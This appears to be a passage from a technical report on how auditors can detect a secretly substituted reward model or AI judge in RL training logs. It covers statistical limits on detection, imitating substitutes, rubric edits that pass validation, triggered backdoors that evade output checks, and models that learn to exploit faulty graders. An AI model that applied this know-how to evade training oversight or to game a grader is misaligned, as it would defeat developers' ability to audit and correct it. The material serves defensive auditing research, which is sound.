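Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the true-positive rate is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 0.2. In the running example, the classifier flags 80 percent of the 20,000 substituted episodes and 20 percent of the other 980,000. That makes 16,000 correct flags and 196,000 mistaken ones, or 21.2 percent of the log. Only 7.5 percent of the flagged episodes were substituted, so a flag on a single episode is almost worthless as evidence. But the total still gives the right answer:

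f = (0.212 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.02

The estimate depends on a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If the false-positive rate were really 21.2 percent, a log with no substitution would produce the same number of flags, so the auditor has to know this rate to well within 1.2 points. With 10,000 independent trusted episodes, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.4 points, which adds an error of about 0.65 points to f. With 100,000, the error in f falls to about 0.2 points. The true-positive rate matters much less. If it were really 0.7 and the auditor assumed 0.8, the formula would return 1.7 percent instead of 2.

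The estimate is much more robust when the substitution is concentrated. If the 20,000 substituted episodes make up half of one topic, the classifier flags 50 percent of that topic, and an error of one or two percentage points in the false-positive rate barely changes the estimate. If the substitute scored an entire block, the classifier flags 80 percent of it. The auditor can then also use features that only a batch of episodes has, such as the slope of score on length or the share of tied scores.

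### Choosing what to flag

A stricter cut-off can make the estimate less sensitive to drift. Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of substituted episodes and 20 percent of honest ones, and its outputs for each grader follow bell curves with equal SDs. A stricter cut-off can lower those rates to 26 percent and 1 percent. The classifier then misses about three-quarters of the substituted episodes, but 35 percent of its flags are correct. If an honest change raised every output by 0.05 SD, the estimated substituted fraction in an honest log would be 2.4 percent at the looser cut-off and 0.6 percent at the stricter one.

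Naming a suspect has a similar advantage. Suppose the classifier has Nasser's accuracy of 77.1 percent and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other eight judges. An auditor who flags every evaluation that the classifier doesn't attribute to the declared judge would catch 97.1 percent of a substitute's evaluations and wrongly flag 22.9 percent of the declared judge's. An auditor who flags only those attributed to one suspected judge would catch 77.1 percent of the suspect's evaluations and wrongly flag 2.9 percent of the declared judge's. The gap between the rates is 74.2 points in both cases, but the lower false-positive rate is easier to measure precisely, and a small relative change in it matters less. However, the second method would miss most episodes scored by any other judge.

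With several suspects, the auditor can estimate all their shares together. The auditor knows from the test data how often each grader's episodes receive each label, and looks for the combination of shares that would reproduce the label frequencies in the log. This works poorly if two suspects' episodes receive nearly the same labels, though the estimate of their combined share may still be reliable.

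### Running a suspect on the logged responses

If the log includes the responses and the suspected substitute is a publicly available reward model, the auditor may not need a classifier. The auditor cannot rerun the declared grader here, but can run the suspected model on logged episodes and check whether its scores match the logged ones.

Chance matches are rare when scores have many possible values. Suppose the difference between the declared grader's and the suspect's scores for the same response has a mean of 0 and an SD of 2 points, and the number format allows steps of 1/32. The two scores would match by chance about 0.6 percent of the time. Among 10,000 random episodes, the auditor would expect about 62 matches if the suspect had scored none of them, and about 261 if it had scored 2 percent. The auditor can then calculate f with the same formula, using a true-positive rate near 1 and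 a false-positive rate of 0.006.

Batch size and other settings can change the last digits of a score, so the auditor may have to accept near matches, which makes chance matches more common. As with reference inputs, judges with only a few possible grades match too often by coincidence. The auditor also has to guess the right model, version and chat template. Finding no matches rules out only the candidates the auditor tried.

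### Substitutes missing from the list

A classifier with a fixed list of graders always returns one of them, even if an unlisted grader produced the scores. The auditor can avoid this by adding a "none of these" option for scores that don't resemble those of any known grader. No one has published a test of this on scores from a training run, but experiments on identifying language models show how much harder identification becomes with this option.

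In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built LIDAR, which identifies the model inside a coding agent from how it checks its work, recovers from failures and handles conflicting instructions. With 24 known models, LIDAR identified the right one in 91.4 to 98.9 percent of cases, depending on the software around the model. They then added models from the same families that LIDAR had no record of. LIDAR still accepted 12 to 15 percent of these as known models, compared with 90 to 100 percent for an older method. The option to answer "unknown" also led LIDAR to reject genuine matches, so it accepted and correctly identified only 71 to 76 percent of the known models.

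LIDAR based each decision on 272 measurements from six coding sessions. A single score contains far less information, so "none of these" would rarely be a reliable answer for one episode. That answer makes more sense for a block or topic, where the auditor can compare many habits at once. If the scores there match neither the declared grader nor any suspect, possible explanations include an unlisted grader and an honest change that nobody recorded.

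When the substitute is unknown, so is its true-positive rate. As with tells, setting that rate to 1 gives a lower bound on f:

f ≥ (0.212 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.015

The classifier could also flag an unlisted substitute's scores less often than the declared grader's. If it flagged only 10 percent of them, the flagged rate in the log would fall to 19.8 percent, and the formula, still with a true-positive rate of 0.8, would give a substituted fraction of −0.3 percent. If the result is too far below zero to be chance, either the false-positive rate has changed or something that isn't on the list scored part of the log, so the auditor shouldn't just round it up to zero. If the classifier flags exactly 20 percent of the unknown substitute's scores, the flagged rate doesn't change.

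### Close relatives of the declared grader

The more the substitute resembles the declared grader, the closer the true-positive and false-positive rates are. If they are 0.25 and 0.2, a substitute that scored 2 percent of the episodes raises the flagged rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Even with a million independent trusted scores to compare with the million in the log, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect this increase only 55 percent of the time, and that assumes the false-positive rate doesn't drift by even 0.1 percentage points.

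Two graders from the same developer don't necessarily score alike. Nasser's classifier easily distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.2, and Li's two versions of Gemini gave different grades to many of the same texts. A reward model retrained from the same language model on the same preferences is likely to be harder to recognise. Banerjee and colleagues' models kept different offsets, but rescaling easily removes these and may leave little difference between the models on reasoning tasks. A substitute trained to imitate the declared grader would be even harder to recognise.

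Before applying the classifier to the log, the auditor can test which suspects the method could detect. For each suspect, the auditor replaces 2 percent of a set of trusted scores with the suspect's scores for the same responses, then checks whether the estimate changes by more than it does between honest runs. If it doesn't, a normal-looking result on the real log doesn't rule out that suspect.

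### When the responses change

The classifier's false-positive rate depends on the responses being scored, which change during training. Suppose the classifier flags 15 percent of the declared grader's scores for short responses and 30 percent of those for long ones. If a third of the responses are long, the overall false-positive rate is 20 percent. If training raises the share of long responses to half, the rate rises to 22.5 percent. An auditor who still used 20 percent would conclude that a substitute produced 4.2 percent of the scores, even if the declared grader had produced them all.

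The auditor can easily correct this error by measuring the two rates separately for short and long responses and estimating f within each group. The same approach works for language, task type and anything else in the log, as long as the trusted stretch has enough examples of each kind. It can't correct for a change that nobody measured, such as a new style of argument that resembles the answers a suspect prefers.

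Differences between graders can also grow during training. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write summaries, their reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its responses, especially if they had different pretraining seeds and the training allowed the model to move far from its starting point. In a separate test, each reward model gave its own top-ranked responses higher scores than the other reward models did. A model trained mostly on the declared grader's scores will tend to produce responses that grader scores highly. A substitute used late in the run may therefore score them lower than the declared grader would, even if it would have given higher scores at the start. An auditor who expects the offset to keep its sign could miss the substitution.

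The verdicts in *Autorubric* suggest that something similar can happen with AI judges. The two judges agreed most about the weakest of the three research systems, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.65, and least about the strongest, with 0.40, since it is easy to agree that a poor report misses the obvious requirements. As the model in training improves, it may therefore become easier to tell which judge scored its responses, but the records from early in the run become less useful for recognising that judge.

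If the auditor has several honest runs that reached the same stage, the classifier's flagged rates in those runs show how much its false-positive rate varies at that stage. If the rates range from 19 to 21 percent, the 21.2 percent in the running example is barely above the honest range, whereas a topic with a flagged rate of 50 percent is far above it.

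## Substitutes trained to imitate the declared grader

An imitating substitute is a grader trained to give the same scores as the declared grader on common inputs. Every test described so far looks for differences between two graders' scores, and good imitation leaves few to find. Good imitation also gives the substitute few ways to affect the training run, because the model receives the same rewards wherever the two graders agree. An auditor's chance of detecting the substitute depends on how many disagreements remain and whether they look unusual.

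### A limit on every test

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of outcomes, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Let P be the distribution of logs when the declared grader scores everything, and Q the distribution when the substitute takes part. Whatever a test computes, it ends up flagging some set of logs and passing the rest. The probability of that set is the false-alarm rate under P and the power under Q, so:

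power ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.03, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate detects the substitute at most 8 percent of the time. Combining several tests doesn't avoid this limit, because the combination is itself a test that flags some set of logs.

Suppose a substitute scores every episode and differs from the declared grader on, on average, one episode in 10 million. A log of a million episodes then has about a 10 percent chance of containing a different score. The distance between the two distributions is therefore at most 0.1, so no test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate can have more than 15 percent power. If the substitute differs on one episode in a thousand, the log contains about 1,000 different scores, and the formula no longer gives a useful limit.

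Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, prove a version of this bound for tests on the outputs of language-model systems. If the output distributions of two systems differ by an average of ε per input, a test on N independent samples has a power at most N × ε above its false-alarm rate. They also prove a result in the other direction. Some test can tell the systems apart, with an error probability of at most δ, after about this many samples:

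N = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 5 percent, that is about 74,000 samples, far fewer than the running example's log contains. But the test in the proof counts occurrences of one event, and choosing that event requires knowing both distributions. For a grader with repeatable scores, the best event to count is a logged score that differs from the declared grader's score for the same response. Counting such scores requires replay, which the auditor can't do here.

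Honest variation lowers the limit further. The auditor has to accept every honest setting, so the relevant distance is between the substituted log and the nearest honest distribution. That distance may be very small when honest drift can shift the scores as much as the substitute does.

### Why harm requires disagreement

The optimiser learns from prompts, responses and scores. If the substitute gives the same score as the declared grader on every episode, training with the same random choices produces the same model. A substitute can therefore change the model only if it disagrees with the declared grader on at least one episode in the run. For a judge that samples its verdicts, agreement means giving each verdict with the same probability.

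A weaker version holds when agreement is nearly perfect. The grader affects the trained model only through the scores in the complete log, so the substitute can raise the probability of any outcome of training, such as a model with a secret loyalty, by at most TV(P, Q). In the case of one disagreement in 10 million episodes, this bound is 10 percentage points. The log has to include the prompts, the responses and every score the optimiser used, because two logs that hold only scores can look identical even when different responses received the high scores.

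Disagreements between the two graders on inputs that never came up in the run don't affect this model. They could matter later if the developer used the same grader to train another model or to choose between versions of this one.

So whenever a substitute has changed the model, the complete log contains scores that the declared grader would not have given, but they are hard to recognise. Suppose a regression predicts a score of 0.2 for a response, with a residual SD of 0.71 as in the earlier example, and the log shows 0.9. The declared grader's score would exceed the prediction by at least that much about 16 percent of the time, so 0.9 looks unremarkable. If the declared grader would actually have given −0.1, the substitute's score differs from it by 1.0, a full SD of the scores, but the regression can't reveal this because −0.1 would also have looked ordinary.

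Disagreement doesn't always cause harm, either, because GRPO cancels an offset shared by every response in a group.

### A thousand disagreements in a million episodes

Suppose an imitating substitute scored all one million episodes in a log. It matched the declared grader's score exactly on 999,000 and scored the other 1,000 too high by 1 SD. The table compares what each method would find if those 1,000 episodes were spread evenly over 1,000 topics of equal size, or all fell in one topic with 5,000 episodes.

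| Method | Spread evenly | All in one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole log | Rises by 0.001 SD, equal to its standard error | The same |
| KS statistic, with a million trusted scores | 0.0004, against a critical value of 0.0019 | The same |
| Mean of each topic | Rises by 0.001 SD, with a standard error of 0.03 SD | Rises by 0.2 SD, with a standard error of 0.014 to 0.03 SD |
| Reference inputs needed for a 95 percent chance of detection | 2,995 | 14, if they come from that topic |
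| Repeated inputs | No mismatches | No mismatches |
| Classifier that normally flags 20 percent of episodes | Flags at most 20.08 percent | Flags at most 36 percent of the topic |

An imitating substitute hardly needs rescaling to make the histograms match, because nearly all its scores are already the same.

Dividing the log into strata works only if the auditor recorded the feature that the disagreements share. If that feature is a style of argument or an opinion, the disagreements may be spread across the recorded topics, as in the middle column.

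Repeated inputs reveal nothing because one grader scored the whole log.

On 999,000 episodes, this substitute scores the way the declared grader does, so a classifier has little to distinguish them by. The figures in the last row generously assume that the classifier flags every disagreement. Even then, if the disagreements are spread evenly, a change of 0.08 percentage points in the classifier's false-positive rate would hide them. Rescoring the logged responses with publicly available suspect models wouldn't help if the substitute is private.

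Using reference inputs is the strongest of these methods, because the auditor has the declared grader's own score for each one. The inputs must still cover the content on which the graders disagree, and the developer's software must not be able to recognise them.

### How closely one model can imitate another

Researchers call this kind of imitation knowledge distillation. A student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and its fidelity is how closely it matches them. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) experimented mostly with small image classifiers and found high fidelity surprisingly hard to achieve. The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of new images of handwritten digits, but on a harder task with 100 categories, the best method reached about 86 percent agreement.

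Part of that agreement had little to do with imitation. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher almost as much, presumably because good classifiers tend to give the same correct answers. An auditor should therefore not treat high agreement between two graders as evidence that one imitates the other.

The gap between student and teacher came mainly from problems with optimisation. In one experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79 percent of the student's training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83 percent after 5,000. Limited capacity couldn't explain the gap, since the gap also appeared when student and teacher had the same design.

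How closely the student matched the teacher depended on the student's starting weights. Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25 percent or less, the student still disagreed with the teacher on many training images. At 37.5 percent, agreement jumped to nearly 100 percent. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training made no measurable difference on new images, where agreement was 77 percent either way.

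These results help explain why a lightly modified copy of the declared grader is harder to detect than a model trained independently to do the same job. The copy starts from the declared grader's final weights, so it keeps the same offset, rounding and scoring patterns except where the modification changes them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that independently trained reward models tend to differ more widely, even when their training configuration is the same.

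Imitation was also incomplete in more recent studies. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that agreement between student and teacher was always below 100 percent, even when the two had the same design. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation improved language models' reasoning while their agreement with the teacher stayed low. These studies tested classifiers and models that answer questions, so their percentages may not apply to reward models, which output a single number.

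If an imitating judge did match 86 percent of the declared judge's grades, an auditor could expose it quickly with reference inputs, as long as the declared judge is consistent. The auditor would need only 20 inputs for a 95 percent chance of detection if the substitute scored the whole log, or about 1,070 if it scored a random 2 percent. With 99.9 percent agreement, those numbers rise to 2,995 and about 150,000.

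Reference inputs may also expose a modified copy if the log keeps raw scores at full precision. Changing a reward model's weights usually shifts many scores slightly, including scores the change wasn't meant to affect. Without recorded scores to compare against, such small shifts can't be distinguished from the ordinary variation between responses.

### Edited instructions that pass validation

A developer can also change an AI judge by editing its rubric, without changing its weights. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied rubric edits that kept a judge accurate on the benchmark used to validate it but made it less accurate on other material (the target). They call this Rubric-Induced Preference Drift. Accuracy is the share of response pairs on which the judge picks the response that people preferred. The table shows the accuracy of their main judge,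 Qwen3-14B, before and after the edits.

| Benchmark and target pair | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Real | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| Helpfulness, Ultra-Creative | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Harmlessness, Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

The largest fall in the judge's accuracy is 27.9 percentage points, to not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. *When Rubrics Backfire*, an abstract for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference that appears to describe the same work, gives the same maximum. This fall came from a deliberate search for rubrics with this effect. When Ding and colleagues tuned the rubric only for the benchmark, the judge's accuracy on the four targets changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points, which suggests that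 an honest revision is likely to do much less damage, though it can do some.

Ordinary checks didn't reliably reveal the problem. In blind comparisons, people and AI evaluators tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. Validating on a second benchmark reduced the fall on Ultra-Real from 9.5 to 4.3 points but left the 27.9-point fall unchanged. A majority vote of three judges recovered at most 3.7 points.

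The drift also carried over into training. Ding and colleagues trained models on preferences from the original and edited rubrics, and another judge preferred the model trained with the edited rubric in only 24 to 43 percent of comparisons. The training used pairwise preferences, so the size of the effect may differ under GRPO.

Comparing verdicts one by one is a much stricter test than comparing total accuracy, which stays the same if a judge gains as many correct verdicts as it loses. For accuracy to fall from 82.6 to 54.7 percent, the judge must have changed its verdict on at least 27.9 percent of the target pairs. If its verdicts are repeatable, 10 reference inputs from the target have a 96 percent chance of including at least one changed verdict. Finding a changed verdict on the benchmark could require many more inputs, because the accuracy figures there only imply changes on about 2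 percent of pairs.

### Altered systems that pass output checks

Su and colleagues tested how well evaluators detect an altered system from its outputs. They changed one of six components at a time, such as the model, its instructions or the software that edits its answers, and collected 7,560 scored examples. A rule-based evaluator accepted 88.6 percent of the altered systems' outputs, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1 percent. Both accepted nearly all the unaltered system's outputs. GPT-5-nano, the stronger evaluator, was better at recognising correct answers, and most of the altered systems' answers were still correct. When asked to look for suspicious outputs, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0 percent of the unaltered system's outputs and 52.6 percent of those from the system with altered instructions.

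A fingerprinting method correctly identified which of three models was used 76.7 percent of the time, but it can't detect edited instructions when the model stays the same. An auditor looking for patterns typical of a particular judge model likewise can't detect a substitute that is the same model with a different rubric.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues gave a system instructions that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the input. On ordinary tasks, all its decisions matched those of the unaltered system. On 58 inputs with the trigger, 81 percent of its outputs were harmful. With two other models, 48 and 100 percent of outputs were harmful, and at least 96.6 percent of each altered system's decisions on ordinary tasks matched those of its unaltered version. The zero-distance case of their theorem requires identical output distributions, and matching decisions on a limited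 set of tasks doesn't prove that.

Comparing hashes revealed the altered instructions without running any tasks, but it missed a similar alteration in the chat template because the list of hashes didn't cover the template.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can, in principle, give it hidden behaviour that testers with limited computing power can't find by choosing inputs and observing outputs. They can't find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes that a standard kind of cryptography is secure. It applies to models deliberately built this way, so an ordinary distilled model or an accidental substitute isn't necessarily as hard to detect.

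Both results concern systems that can cause harm after testing, on inputs that the tests didn't include. By the end of a training run, a grader has received every input through which it could affect the trained model. Hidden behaviour had no effect if its trigger never occurred. If the trigger did occur, the complete log contains the affected episodes, and replaying all of them would reveal the disagreement. Reference inputs could still miss it, however many the auditor inserted.

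### How much disagreement it takes to change a model

Many experiments suggest that training tolerates a good deal of random error in the scores. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of imperfect graders, mainly for tasks with right and wrong answers. If a grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, independently of anything else about the answer, the learning signal shrinks by the factor:

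J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

This is exact when the software subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if a substitute scores a random 2 percent of episodes and gets a fifth of those wrong, both error rates are 0.4 percent and J is 0.992, so the model learns almost as fast as it would without the substitute.

Larger error rates can also have little effect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the rewards for coding problems. With 10 percent noise applied to whole groups, two models reached late validation scores of 0.895 and 0.883, compared with 0.884 for each without noise. Performance dropped substantially at 40 percent noise and above. According to Gupta and Joshi, applying 10 percent noise to individual responses in the same study lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is consistent with errors doing more damage when they change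 comparisons within a group.

Tolerance of reward errors varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0 percent on a maths test after the rewards for 40 percent of questions had been reversed, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

Replacing one real judge with another may also leave average performance close to the original. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with different AI judges. They tested two ways of choosing an inexpensive judge, and the resulting models scored on average 1.0 and 2.7 points below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. The gap reached 6.2 points on one set of medical tasks, and one very weak judge left the smallest model worse than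 before training. The experiments covered only Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and included no controlled repeats across random seeds.

Those results are reassuring about substitutions made to save money. They are less informative about a substitute that someone chose for another purpose, because an average over many tasks can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes on one topic.

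Consistent errors can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 percent when it was "python", compared with 85.6 percent for a correct grader. Accuracy collapsed with "python" because the model learned to write code-like text and make up the result. Egashira and colleagues found that this could happen even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

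The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded pattern and how much advantage it brought. When the grader rewarded the pattern only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Some consistent errors are harmless because the model can't learn to trigger them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, faulty tests for code raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

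Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They caution that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Most of these errors also concern whether answers are right or wrong, but a substitute could change opinions or style without lowering accuracy.

An auditor therefore can't infer from a small number of disagreements that the substitute was harmless. A thousand random disagreements in a million episodes would probably have no noticeable effect, but a thousand that all reward one behaviour might teach it to the model, if the model can produce that behaviour more often. None of the experiments above establishes how few disagreements would be enough to teach a behaviour.

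When the model does learn the behaviour, the disagreements become common. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader accepted wrong answers close to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. In a real log, this increase would appear as a rise in scores, much like the rise from ordinary learning or from an exploit of the declared grader. Even if the responses showed a habit spreading as the scores rose, the auditor would still need to know whether the declared grader would have rewarded it too.
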